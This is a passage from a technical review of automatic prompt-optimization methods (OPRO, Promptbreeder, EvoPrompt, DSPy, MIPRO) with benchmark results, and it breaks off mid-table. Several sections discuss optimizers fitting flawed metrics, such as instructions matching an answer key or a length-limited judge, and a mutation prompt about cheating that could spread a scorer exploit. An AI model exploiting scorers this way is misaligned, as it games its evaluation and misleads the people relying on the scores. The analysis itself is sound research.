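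The models sometimes made up function values, or repeated an earlier pair just after writing that they would give a new one. They also tended to change one number at a time. When all the best pairs had too small a slope and too large an intercept, correcting either alone could make the error worse, so the search got stuck. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long narrow valley, the minimum was at (20, 400), but the search often ended near (0, 0) because big early drops in the function's value led it there.

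### School mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard

On GSM8K, the main task model was PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model without instruction training. Its answer began with the instruction being tested. "Let's think step by step", the best-known human-written prompt of the time, scored 71.8% on the test problems. The optimizer, an instruction-trained version of the same model, started from "Let's solve the problem" (60.8%) and eventually produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%.

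Most of the improvement came early. By the sixth step the search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2% on the tuning sample, and another hundred steps added only two points. The choice of optimizer model also mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo unexpectedly did better than GPT-4, with a best instruction that reached 78.5% compared with 74.5%.

The gains were much smaller with text-bison, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Its best OPRO instruction scored 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for the best human-written one, and GPT-4's proposal did worse than "Let's think step by step". For each pair of models, Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy. Selecting this way favors instructions that scored well partly by chance, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. However, the "deep breath" instruction also beat the best human-written prompt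 on two other sets of mathematics problems, by 7.8 and 5.9 points.

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 BIG-Bench tasks that earlier models found difficult. OPRO used 20% of each task's examples, at most 50 questions, for tuning. Its instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the tuning questions than on the test questions, which is unsurprising with so few tuning questions and no separate validation set.

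### Following a trend, or drawing on prior knowledge

The optimizer model might infer from the scores what separates good instructions from bad ones and extend that pattern. Or it might suggest phrases it already associates with good answers, which the scoring step then ranks. In the invented example, both methods lead to the same proposal. The scores rise as the requested answer gets shorter, but the example answer is also a single word, and the model has probably read many prompts for tests of this kind, so it could have made the proposal without using the scores.

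Yang and colleagues changed parts of the meta-prompt to see which mattered. Results got worse when they hid the scores but kept the order, and when they removed the task examples. Listing the instructions from best to worst or in random order also gave worse results, perhaps because models tend to imitate the text nearest the end of a prompt. They also had the optimizer model write 50 instructions at once, given only the task examples and the starting instruction. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction on GSM8K, while the normal loop had found "Let's do the math!" after about as many attempts.

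That model therefore needed more than prior knowledge. It may still not have found a trend in the scores, because keeping the best 20 instructions and asking for something similar can work without analyzing the scores. There are also few smooth trends to find, since similar instructions can score very differently. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored 49.4%.

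A cleaner test takes away the prior knowledge. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, had three open-weight models minimize unknown functions, supplying only the bounds and the model's own past guesses with their values. Each search had 50 trials. The comparison was CMA-ES, a standard numerical method that keeps a cloud of points and shifts and reshapes it as results come in. Averaged over the models, the results were:

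| Problems | Language model better | CMA-ES better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 two-dimensional functions with many local minima | 82 | 18 |
| 100 two-dimensional problems from physics | 40 | 60 |
| 48 standard two-dimensional test functions | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard five-dimensional test functions | 13 | 35 |

The models moved in nearly straight lines and searched little of the space. When Redko and colleagues gave them ten random points and asked for more, the next guess always fell close to the best point so far, even when the prompt told the model to act as a Bayesian optimizer, which deliberately explores uncertain regions. The models did follow the scores, but crudely. Staying near the best point works when there are many good points, but not when the only good one is far away. Redko and colleagues suggest that this strategy comes from prior knowledge, because the models' written reasoning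 imitates gradient descent.

The same study also varied how familiar the subject was. Models wrote programs for graphics chips in CUDA, which is common in public code, and in TVM IR, which is much rarer, and received feedback after each attempt. The share of programs that compiled and ran correctly generally rose from round to round in CUDA and fell in TVM IR. Feedback therefore helped mainly where the model had already learned enough to use it. If the same holds for prompts, OPRO works as well as it does partly because language models were trained on many instructions and much advice about writing them.

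Other comparisons also found that scores alone are a weak basis for search. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) gave language models and classical optimizers 1,608 function evaluations each, and the language models did substantially worse, generally more so in higher dimensions. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) gave the models information that OPRO had withheld: the formula, the constraints and a hint about the structure of the solution. The models often got the structure right but made arithmetic and formatting errors, especially in larger problems. They were much more reliable when the feedback identified the specific error, such as a total over budget. *SemanticOpt* (2025) instead trains a model to optimize, using records of past searches and descriptions of the problem.

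### Small models as optimizers

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, using each as both optimizer and task model. With Llama-2-70b, OPRO's best instruction scored 28.0%, while "Let's think step by step" scored 39.4%, and adding two worked examples to that phrase raised the score to 48.7%. Llama-2-13b and Mistral 7B also did worse with OPRO than with either simple prompt. Gemini-Pro, the one large model in the study, improved from 71.3% to 76.9%. On the regression problem, Llama-2-13b's output was a message that gradient descent wasn't working and a request for help.

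The exception was Llama-2-7b, whose score rose from 24.3% to 29.8% with the instruction "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with word problems. OPRO also selected this phrase for Llama-2-70b, but it did badly there. Selecting instructions by score can evidently find wording that helps one model for no apparent reason.

The wording of the request to the optimizer model, which people still write by hand, also made a large difference. Four versions gave Llama-2-13b final scores between 10.4% and 31.2%. Each model served as both optimizer and task model, so the study can't fully separate the effect of poor proposals from that of a task model that responds erratically to instructions. If the starting list had included "Let's think step by step", the search could have returned that phrase and avoided most of the losses.

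### Current models that run the search

OPRO runs a fixed loop in which the optimizer model only writes the next instruction. In 2026, several groups let the optimizer model control the loop too, so that it decides what to test, which transcripts to read and when to stop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared it with GEPA, using the same optimizer model and the same number of task-model calls. Their agent scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher than GEPA on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, and 11.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, the small task model, Llama 3.1-8B, scored 81.2% before any tuning, which was already higher than OPRO's best result in 2023.

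The agent also took steps that it could not have inferred from any local trend. In one task, it had to place 12 points in a square so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible. It noticed that its best layout was symmetrical, used the symmetry to reduce the 24 coordinates to two unknowns, and solved for them, matching the best known result.

Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, gave GPT-5.5 similar freedom to improve a file of instructions for another model. GPT-5.5 won 12 of 14 comparisons with SkillOpt and GEPA, tied one and lost one by 0.21 points, though each score comes from a single run. They also tested prior knowledge directly by having GPT-5.5 rewrite the instructions once from a description of the task, without examples, transcripts or scores.

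| Task and task model | Starting instructions | One rewrite from prior knowledge | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, Qwen3.5-4B | 66.9% | 69.0% | 75.1% |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| LiveMathematicianBench, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 27.4% | 65.3% |
| LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 34.7% | 68.5% |

On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, prior knowledge accounted for a quarter of the gain with one task model and more than half with the other. On the mathematics benchmark, prior knowledge hurt performance, and the whole gain came from interaction with the task. The experiment is good evidence that current models learn from feedback, but because that feedback included transcripts as well as scores, it is not good evidence that they could do as well with scores alone.

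Small models also remain weak optimizers. With Qwen3.5-27B as the optimizer model, SkillOpt's fixed procedure beat the free search by 9.7 points on the mathematics and 3.5 on SearchQA. Qwen3.5-4B never produced a valid action in the free search, so nothing ran. Xue and Yang conclude that weaker optimizer models need a fixed procedure and stronger ones can do without it.

### Which model gets the scores

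In OPRO, only the optimizer model's prompt includes the request for the highest possible score. The task model receives a problem and an instruction such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", but no scores or record of the search. If anything optimizes for the metric, it is the optimizer model or the loop as a whole, and only during tuning.

Information about the metric can still reach the task model inside the instruction. OPRO's meta-prompt includes correct answers and the rule for when an answer counts as wrong, so the optimizer model could describe either one in the instruction it writes. Some wording from the meta-prompt does seem to end up in instructions. In one meta-prompt, Yang and colleagues ask for text to "enhance the precision in solving diverse grade school math problems". The winning Gemini-Pro instruction in Zhang and colleagues' study begins "To attain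 the utmost precision in solving diverse grade school mathematical problems". Zhang and colleagues take this wording as a sign that Gemini-Pro understood the task, but they followed OPRO's published code, so the model may have copied it from the meta-prompt.

An instruction can also match patterns in a task's answer key without mentioning the key. OPRO's best instruction for text-bison scored 91.6% on a BIG-Bench Hard task about recommending a film similar to several others. The instruction asked for the highest-rated similar film with a similar IMDb rating and the same year of release. Ratings and release years may be a sensible guide to similarity, or they may reflect how someone built the answer key.

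Withholding the scores from the optimizer model does not prevent such fitting. Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, had GPT-4o shorten, lengthen or reorder prompts, or add examples to them, without seeing any scores, while a separate program kept the best results. On a reasoning task, accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on the development set, which had only five questions, and from 20% to 50% on the test set, which had only ten. The search often selected the shortening step and never the lengthening one. This may be partly because, on three of the five tasks, a model judge scored the answers and rejected any that were more than three times as long as the expected answer.

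The newer systems restrict what the optimizer model can learn about the final test. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) gives coding agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 a budget of $5 to $25 to improve another agent. The coding agents may read the training examples, change the other agent's prompts and code, and test it at any time, but a separate evaluator scores the frozen result on the test tasks. Li and colleagues' agent can read full transcripts from training tasks but gets only the overall accuracy on validation tasks. This restriction reduced overfitting in their tests.

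Their agent also doesn't have to return the prompt with the highest validation score. At the end, it reviews the whole search and picks a prompt or writes a new one, a step OPRO lacks. On tasks with little validation data, its choice sometimes did better on the test set than the top-scoring prompt. The review lets the agent treat scores as evidence about the task rather than as the goal, so it can pass over a high score that looks lucky.

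## Promptbreeder: evolving prompts and the instructions that change them

In OPRO, people write the request to the optimizer model and it never changes, although its wording can strongly affect the results. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind evolve such requests too. Their system keeps a population of prompts, each paired with an instruction for rewriting it, and evolves both. They call this "self-referential self-improvement". The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s on neural networks that change their own weights, including the weights that control the changes. Promptbreeder does something similar with text, without changing the model's weights.

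### One generation

The population consists of 50 units, each of which normally holds two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model responds to the question using the first task prompt, then produces the final answer from that response and the second task prompt, so a unit is a small pipeline with two modules. The mutation prompt is an instruction for changing a task prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". In the few-shot version, a unit also carries a few worked solutions that reached the right answer, as demonstrations.

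To create the first units, the program joins a short description of the problem to a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". The model then turns the combined text into a task prompt. Fernando and colleagues wrote the 56 mutation prompts and 39 thinking styles by hand.

A unit's fitness is the number of correct answers it gives on 100 random training questions. The program draws two units and compares their fitness. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it replaces the loser. Here are two invented units for the answer module of the question-answering pipeline:

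| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| First task prompt | Find the passage about the place. | Decide which fact the question asks for. |
| Second task prompt | State the answer. | Answer the question from the passages. |
| Mutation prompt | Add an unexpected twist to this instruction. | Explain this instruction as if to a child. |
| Correct out of 100 | 38 | 45 |

Unit B wins, so the program copies it and picks a mutation operator at random, in this case one that changes the mutation prompt first. The model receives the request "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" followed by B's mutation prompt, and returns "Restate this instruction in one short, plain sentence". It then applies this new mutation prompt to B's second task prompt and gets "Give only the name, number or date". The resulting unit replaces A.

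The other 48 units go through the same process in pairs, so one generation replaces half the population. The new unit is still untested. If it scores 52 in its next tournament and wins, its mutation prompt is copied along with its task prompts. If it scores 30 and loses, both disappear. The mutation prompt has no score of its own, so it can spread just because its unit has good task prompts.

### The mutation operators

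Fernando and colleagues describe nine operators in five classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model applies the unit's mutation prompt to its task prompt. |
| Estimation of distribution | The model receives a list of the population's task prompts, without near-duplicates, and continues it. |
| Hypermutation | The model rewrites the mutation prompt and applies the new version to the task prompt. |
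| Lamarckian mutation | The model receives correct worked solutions and infers the instruction that led to them. |
| Crossover and context shuffling | A task prompt from another unit, usually a high-scoring one, replaces the unit's own. |

Direct mutation computes a new task prompt P′ = LLM(M + P), where P is the current task prompt, M is the mutation prompt and + joins two texts. Hypermutation adds an earlier step that rewrites the mutation prompt as M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is the request to summarize and improve.

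Unlike OPRO, Promptbreeder does not include scores in its lists of prompts. In early trials, the model did not use the scores and copied entries from the list. One operator sorts the prompts from worst to best, but the list's heading falsely describes the order as best to worst. Without the false heading, the model's proposals were too similar to the last entry.

### Results in 2023 and 2024

The main experiments used PaLM 2-L both to answer questions and to write new prompts. This Google model, which had no instruction training, was also used in OPRO's tests. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, Promptbreeder's best prompt scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's. That prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. A model trained only to continue text has probably seen many worked answers under that heading.

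Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2024) added two baselines in the conference version of *Promptbreeder*. One uses the problem description as both task prompts. The other generates 2,000 starting prompts without evolving them. A full Promptbreeder run involves 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations, so the number of attempts is similar. All figures are test accuracy in percent, without demonstrations.

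| Dataset | "Let's think step by step" | Problem description | 2,000 starting prompts | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 92.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 74.2 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.7 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 37.4 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 66.5 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.9 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
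| StrategyQA | 37.3 | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |

Evolution added 18.4 points on GSM8K over the 2,000 starting prompts, but an average of only 2.2 points on the other seven datasets. On AddSub and CommonsenseQA, the plain problem description scored within 0.1 points of the evolved prompts. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so a score of 15.9% suggests that the model often didn't answer "yes" or "no". Much of the apparent gain there may come from getting it to do so.

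Evolution helped more clearly with detecting hate speech, where two long evolved prompts scored 89% and a one-line instruction scored 80%. With demonstrations, scores were mostly a little higher, but the task prompts often turned into nonsense, such as a winning prompt for SVAMP that was a pair of dates. Fernando and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mattered more than the prompts in these cases.

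These results are for a model from 2023. In Li and colleagues' later tests, a much smaller model did nearly as well on GSM8K before any tuning.

### What hypermutation added

To test the self-referential part, Fernando and colleagues replaced the hypermutation operators with direct mutation and ran a population of 10 for 200 evaluations. Average fitness over the run fell by 16.4 points on StrategyQA, by about 4 on GSM8K and MultiArith, and by less than 2 on four other datasets. On SingleEq it rose by 1.8. Replacing the varied starting prompts with the problem description lowered fitness more on seven of the eight datasets. The average loss was 8.7 points, compared with 3.3 for removing hypermutation. The experiment measured the whole population's fitness on training questions, so it does not show how much hypermutation improves the best final prompt on test questions.

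On GSM8K, hypermutation that wrote a new mutation prompt from scratch produced a child fitter than its parent in 42% of cases, and hypermutation that rewrote an existing one did so in 23%, compared with 12% for direct mutation. But if parent and child answer different random questions, even an exact copy of the parent would score higher nearly half the time, so the 42% rate doesn't prove real improvement. Hypermutation from scratch also uses only the problem description and a thinking style, so it can't build on improvements to earlier mutation prompts.

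The most successful mutation prompts from the same run give another reason for doubt. The top one, with a success rate of 24%, is "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is the handwritten H with a different spelling. The third asks for an explanation of the instruction as a good teacher would give it to a child, and is almost word for word one of the 56 handwritten mutation prompts. Two others, which ask for simpler wording, seem to be new, but neither did as well as H.

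The search also yields little evidence about which mutation prompts are good. A run of 1,000 evaluations has 500 tournaments and produces 500 children. Only one of the nine equally likely operators applies a unit's existing mutation prompt directly, so it produces about 56 of these children, in a population that starts with 50 units. Most mutation prompts therefore get very few trials before they spread or disappear.

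### What improves and what stays fixed

Promptbreeder improves its task prompts and changes the instructions that produce them. In the mathematics runs, it also evolves the randomness with which the model writes new prompts. The model's weights, the list of operators, the tournament and H stay fixed. H changes M and M changes P, but nothing changes H, so the self-reference stops after one level. Each unit also always applies its two task prompts in the same order. Fernando and colleagues call this fixed order a limitation, since the system adapts the content of the prompts but not the procedure for using them.

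The metric is fixed too. Fernando and colleagues write that Promptbreeder invents new ways to produce variants but no new ways to evaluate them. This keeps the search tied to the task as far as the metric measures it, but does not protect the search from flaws in the metric. One of the handwritten mutation prompts asks how to help someone cheat on the instruction. If it led to a prompt that exploited the scorer, that prompt would spread, because only the score decides a tournament. Neither the model that wrote the prompt nor the model that later used it would need any information about the scores, so the pipeline could contain a fixed exploit without either model trying to raise the score.

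Promptbreeder's gains are limited because it can bring out abilities the model already has but doesn't train new ones. The gains also depend on the problem description. The final GSM8K score was 66.6% with a poor description and 57.7% with a misleading one, which is below the 60.1% that the ordinary description scored without evolution.

Noise also slows the search. If one prompt would answer 80% of all questions correctly and another 76%, the worse one will win about a quarter of tournaments played on separate batches of 100 questions. Fernando and colleagues accepted this noise because they expected a fixed batch to produce prompts that generalized less well. Larger batches would reduce the noise, but a run of 20 generations already takes 100,000 rollouts, about 300 million input tokens and 12 hours.

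Promptbreeder also does not get better at improving prompts from one task to the next, because it carries nothing over. The user keeps the winning task prompts but has no further use for the evolved mutation prompts, and a new task starts again from the handwritten lists.

### EvoPrompt: evolution with fixed instructions

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, describes a simpler evolutionary method. People write the instructions for combining and changing prompts, and these instructions stay fixed. The population starts with human-written prompts and variations on them. One version combines two good prompts and then alters the result. The other, based on a numerical method called differential evolution, finds where two prompts differ, changes only those parts and works them into the best prompt so far. With Alpaca-7b, a small open model, the two versions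 averaged 76.3% and 77.1% on seven text-classification datasets, compared with 71.1% for human-written instructions and 73.8% for APE. Guo and colleagues did not test Promptbreeder, but their results show that evolving prompts can help even when the mutation instructions do not evolve.

### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still use Promptbreeder as a baseline. *DelvePO* (2025) compares its method with Promptbreeder, APE and EvoPrompt, and *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) includes Promptbreeder among its baselines. To avoid starting over on each task, the second paper proposes a system that stores successful strategies and common mistakes in a memory that later tasks can use.

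Many other studies leave Promptbreeder out of their comparisons. *RLPE* (2026) compares its method with GEPA and TextGrad, and *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) uses MIPROv2 and GEPA. *PrefPO* (2026), which aimed to test against leading, widely used methods, chose GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) mentions Promptbreeder as related work but compares its method only with GEPA.

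Evolutionary search has remained popular, but newer methods use more information. *APEX* (2026) describes evolutionary search with written feedback as the most effective approach so far. A mutation prompt that asks a model to explain an instruction to a child stays the same whatever mistakes the pipeline makes, whereas an optimizer model that is shown those mistakes can address them. Promptbreeder's Lamarckian operator does use the model's worked solutions, but only those that reached the right answer.

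Sometimes no such feedback is available, for instance when a company knows only how many users came back after a change to a prompt. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation on ten tasks, with one overall score per prompt and a limit of 30 prompts. Thirty evaluations would not cover one generation of the original Promptbreeder. The paper tested an adaptation of Promptbreeder without the self-referential part, so the mutation instructions stayed fixed. The paper's own method, which fits a statistical model to features of the prompts, had the best overall results.

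Later systems also improve the way they make changes, with better evidence that this helps. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), a fast loop edits an agent's written skills and a slow loop revises how those edits are made. Freezing the slow loop lowered test accuracy from 55.3% to 48.9% on OfficeQA, from 45.3% to 37.2% on SealQA and from 94.2% to 92.3% on ALFWorld. *One Prompt Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports a larger effect in personalized information extraction, where removing the outer loop cut the success rate from 74.6% to 57.6%. Both tests used held-out tasks, unlike Promptbreeder's ablation. A stricter test would compare each full system with a version that uses the outer loop's model calls for additional ordinary edits.

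Some later systems omit the extra level. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, can evolve the background information and advice in its own prompts, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that neither its own system nor OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, includes this feature. Other recent systems go further than Promptbreeder and rewrite the optimizer's code.

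## DSPy and MIPRO: tuning the instructions and examples of every module

OPRO tunes one prompt, and Promptbreeder tunes two that always run in the same order. DSPy, a Python library that began at Stanford, handles pipelines with any number of modules. The developer writes the pipeline as an ordinary program and leaves the prompts to an optimizer. In September 2023, Khattab and colleagues found that the code of LangChain, a popular library for building such systems, contained 50 strings of more than 1,000 characters, most of them handwritten prompts, while DSPy's code contained no strings that long.

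### Signatures, modules and optimizers

A signature names the inputs and intended outputs of a model call, as in `question -> answer`. DSPy builds a prompt from these names, so the model writes something different for a field called `search_query` than for one called `answer`.

A module combines a signature with a way of prompting. The simplest, `Predict`, asks for the output directly, and `ChainOfThought` has the model write out its reasoning first. Each module also has slots for an instruction, a choice of model and a list of demonstrations that starts empty.

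An optimizer takes the program, some training tasks and a metric, and returns the same program with better contents in those slots. Here is the two-search pipeline for HotpotQA, slightly simplified:

```
class TwoSearches(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.ask = dspy.ChainOfThought("context, question -> search_query")
        self.reply = dspy.ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

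    def forward(self, question):
        found = []
        for step in range(2):
            q = self.ask(context=found, question=question)
            found += search(q.search_query)
        return self.reply(context=found, question=question)

tuner = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=exact_match)
tuned = tuner.compile(TwoSearches(), trainset=questions)
```

The last two lines do the tuning. Each training question needs a correct final answer, but nobody has to write a good search query for it.

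### Bootstrapping demonstrations

`BootstrapFewShot`, the simplest of the optimizers, runs the untuned pipeline on one training question at a time and records a trace of the inputs and outputs of every model call. If the final answer passes the metric, the optimizer copies each call into the demonstration list of the module that made it; otherwise it discards the trace. It stops when it has enough demonstrations.

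Suppose both queries for the Madeira question find the right articles and the answer module gives the right number. This run yields two demonstrations for the query module and one for the answer module. The query module now has an example of a good second query, although the metric scored only the final number.

The optimizer can use the final score to tune the middle modules because good queries lead to right answers more often than bad ones do. Suppose half of all second queries are good, and a good query leads to an accepted answer 60% of the time. A bad query does so only 10% of the time, when the model happens to know the fact already. Out of 100 runs, 30 pass with a good query and 5 with a bad one, so good queries make up 86% of the traces that the optimizer keeps, compared with 50% of all traces.

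The filter works less well when bad intermediate steps often still lead to the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, a pipeline that retrieves useless passages is still right about half the time. Even if good queries led to the right answer 90% of the time, 25 of the 70 passing traces would contain a bad query. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues explicitly assume that every step of a trace is correct if the output scores above a threshold.

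Khattab and colleagues print a prompt for the query module that has demonstrations of both kinds. In one, the question is about the birth year of the author of a documentary series, and the query is "Jeremy Paxman birth year". In the other, the first search found an article on the *Twilight* novels, but the second query leaves out the name *Twilight* and is about when the first of the vampire-themed romances came out. That run passed anyway, perhaps because the first search had found what the answer module needed.

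A stricter metric can remove some of the lucky traces. An example metric from Khattab and colleagues also requires the answer to appear in one of the passages, which rules out answers from the model's memory. This requirement doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, where the right answer need not appear in any passage.

Another remedy is to test the demonstrations. `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` repeats the procedure with the training questions in different orders, scores each resulting program on validation questions and returns the best. A set of misleading demonstrations should score poorly here, even though every trace in it passed.

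### What bootstrapping achieved in 2023

Bootstrapping raised the two-search pipeline's exact-match score on test questions by 8.4 points with GPT-3.5 and by 5.1 points with Llama-2-13b-chat, a small open model. Khattab and colleagues also measured how often the searches found both articles that a question required. With Llama, this rate rose from 30.8% to 43.5%, which is good evidence that tuning to a final score can improve a module in the middle of a pipeline. With GPT-3.5, it rose only from 40.8% to 43.8%, so most of that model's gain probably came from the answer module.

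For GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the simplest program was a single call that asked GPT-3.5 for the answer, with no field for reasoning. It scored 25.2% on test problems. Khattab and colleagues bootstrapped it twice, using the tuned program from the first round to produce the traces for the second, and the score rose to 61.7%.

When they read the resulting prompts, they found demonstrations that worked through the whole calculation in the answer field. The metric allowed this because it checked only the last number in the output. Presumably the untuned model sometimes reasoned there without being told to and was right more often when it did, so the filter kept a disproportionate number of those runs. The demonstrations then led the model to reason there regularly.

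With a `ChainOfThought` module, which has a dedicated field for reasoning, demonstrations bootstrapped from the model's own successful runs worked about as well as demonstrations with human-written reasoning (72.9% versus 72.4%).

The same traces can also train a model's weights. Khattab and colleagues used them to train T5-Large, which has only 770 million parameters. The trained model answered 39.3% of the HotpotQA development questions correctly, while GPT-3.5 with randomly chosen demonstrations scored 36.9% on the same questions.

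### MIPRO: proposing first, searching afterwards

The first DSPy optimizers left the instructions unchanged. In 2024, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced MIPRO, which tunes the instructions and demonstrations of every module together in three steps.

1. It bootstraps several alternative sets of demonstrations for each module, as above.
2. An optimizer model writes several alternative instructions for each module.
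3. A statistical search looks for the combination that scores best.

In the second step, the optimizer model reads batches of training examples and notes patterns until it has nothing to add, then condenses the notes into two or three sentences. The summary of HotpotQA described trivia-style questions on music, film, history and literature, and suggested they would suit a quiz app. The optimizer model also summarizes the pipeline's code. It then writes an instruction from both summaries, some bootstrapped demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip, such as to keep the instruction simple, give the model a persona or describe a high-stakes situation.

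OPRO-style instructions improved scores on HotpotQA by about 3 points, but only when they were written using the summaries and other background. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negations, that background made the instructions slightly worse.

### Searching 81 combinations

Suppose MIPRO has prepared three instructions and three sets of demonstrations for each of the two modules. It has to make four choices with three options each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible pipelines. Testing all of them on 300 validation questions would take 24,300 rollouts.

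MIPRO instead tests one combination at a time on a small random batch. Here are six invented trials on batches of 35 questions:

| Trial | Query instruction | Query demonstrations | Answer instruction | Answer demonstrations | Correct out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
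| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 16 |

Chance typically moves a score on 35 questions by about three answers, so a single trial is weak evidence, but the six trials together show a clear pattern. The three best trials were the only ones that used the third set of query demonstrations, and two of them also used the second set of answer demonstrations. Each instruction appears once among the three best trials and once among the three worst, so there is no reason yet to prefer any of them.

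A surrogate model turns such patterns into the next proposal. It is a cheap statistical model that predicts how well a combination would score without running the pipeline. MIPRO uses a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which divides the past trials into a better group and the rest. It then looks for a combination x with a high value of

l(x) / g(x)

where l(x) is the estimated probability of finding x in the better group and g(x) the probability of finding it in the rest. All options start out equally likely, so an option doesn't drop out after one bad trial. After the six trials above, the next proposal would probably combine the third set of query demonstrations and the second set of answer demonstrations with a pair of instructions that has not yet run.

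Every few trials, MIPRO runs the combination with the best average so far on the full set of questions. DSPy's documentation for MIPROv2, the current version, gives a default of 35 questions per batch and a full evaluation after every five trials. With 15 trials, the example would take 525 rollouts in small batches and 900 in three full evaluations. That is 6% of the rollouts needed to test every combination on the full set, and the search would try at most 15 of the 81 combinations.

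The real searches tried a much smaller share of the possible combinations. For HotpotQA, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues prepared 30 instructions and 30 demonstration sets for each of two modules, which makes 810,000 combinations, and ran about 300 small trials. This was feasible because each trial tested four options at once, an instruction and a demonstration set for each module, so each option appeared in about ten trials on average. As a rule of thumb, they kept the number of options for each choice below T/v, where T is the number of trials and v is the number of choices to make.

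The surrogate model assigns credit to modules by comparing trials, so, unlike in OPRO, the optimizer model doesn't have to interpret the scores. But the options are fixed before the search begins, so the search can't add a rule that the task requires if none of the three instructions includes it.

### Examples or instructions

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared tuning instructions, tuning demonstrations and tuning both on seven tasks. Llama-3-8B did the tasks, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the instructions. The figures are test scores in percent, averaged over five runs. The instructions column shows results for MIPRO without demonstrations, and the demonstrations column shows results for bootstrapping with random search.

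| Task | Untuned | Instructions | Demonstrations | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe (logic with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, with a misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
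| Heart disease (diagnosis) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations helped more than instructions on six of the seven tasks. The gap was small on ScoNe, where another method that tuned only instructions reached 76.1%. MIPRO had the best score on five tasks, but its HotpotQA score was within a point of the score from demonstrations alone.

The exception was a version of HotpotQA made to favor instructions. Names of people had to be in lowercase, places had to have no punctuation, dates had to end with "Peace!", and all other answers had to be in capitals. The starting instruction stated these rules. A few demonstrations can't easily convey four conditional rules, so instructions alone did better than demonstrations alone.

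Demonstrations may help by conveying a way of reasoning, or only by showing the accepted form of an answer. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues favor the first explanation, since some sets of demonstrations did much better than others although all of them presumably had the right form. The heart disease result partly supports the second. The untuned pipeline was right 26.8% of the time on a question with two possible answers, where random guessing would be right about half the time. Poor diagnosis alone is unlikely to explain so low a score, so the scorer probably rejected many answers because of their form.

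Most of the gain from tuning demonstrations came from having good ones to choose from, and the surrogate model contributed less. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used it to choose demonstrations, it beat random search by 0.4 points on both HotpotQA and HoVer, which was not statistically significant, and by 2 points on ScoNe.

### Results in applied work

In these experiments, the untuned prompts were short and the task model was small, which left a lot of room for improvement. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) tried DSPy on a company's production tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the task model.

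| Task | What they tuned | Before | After |
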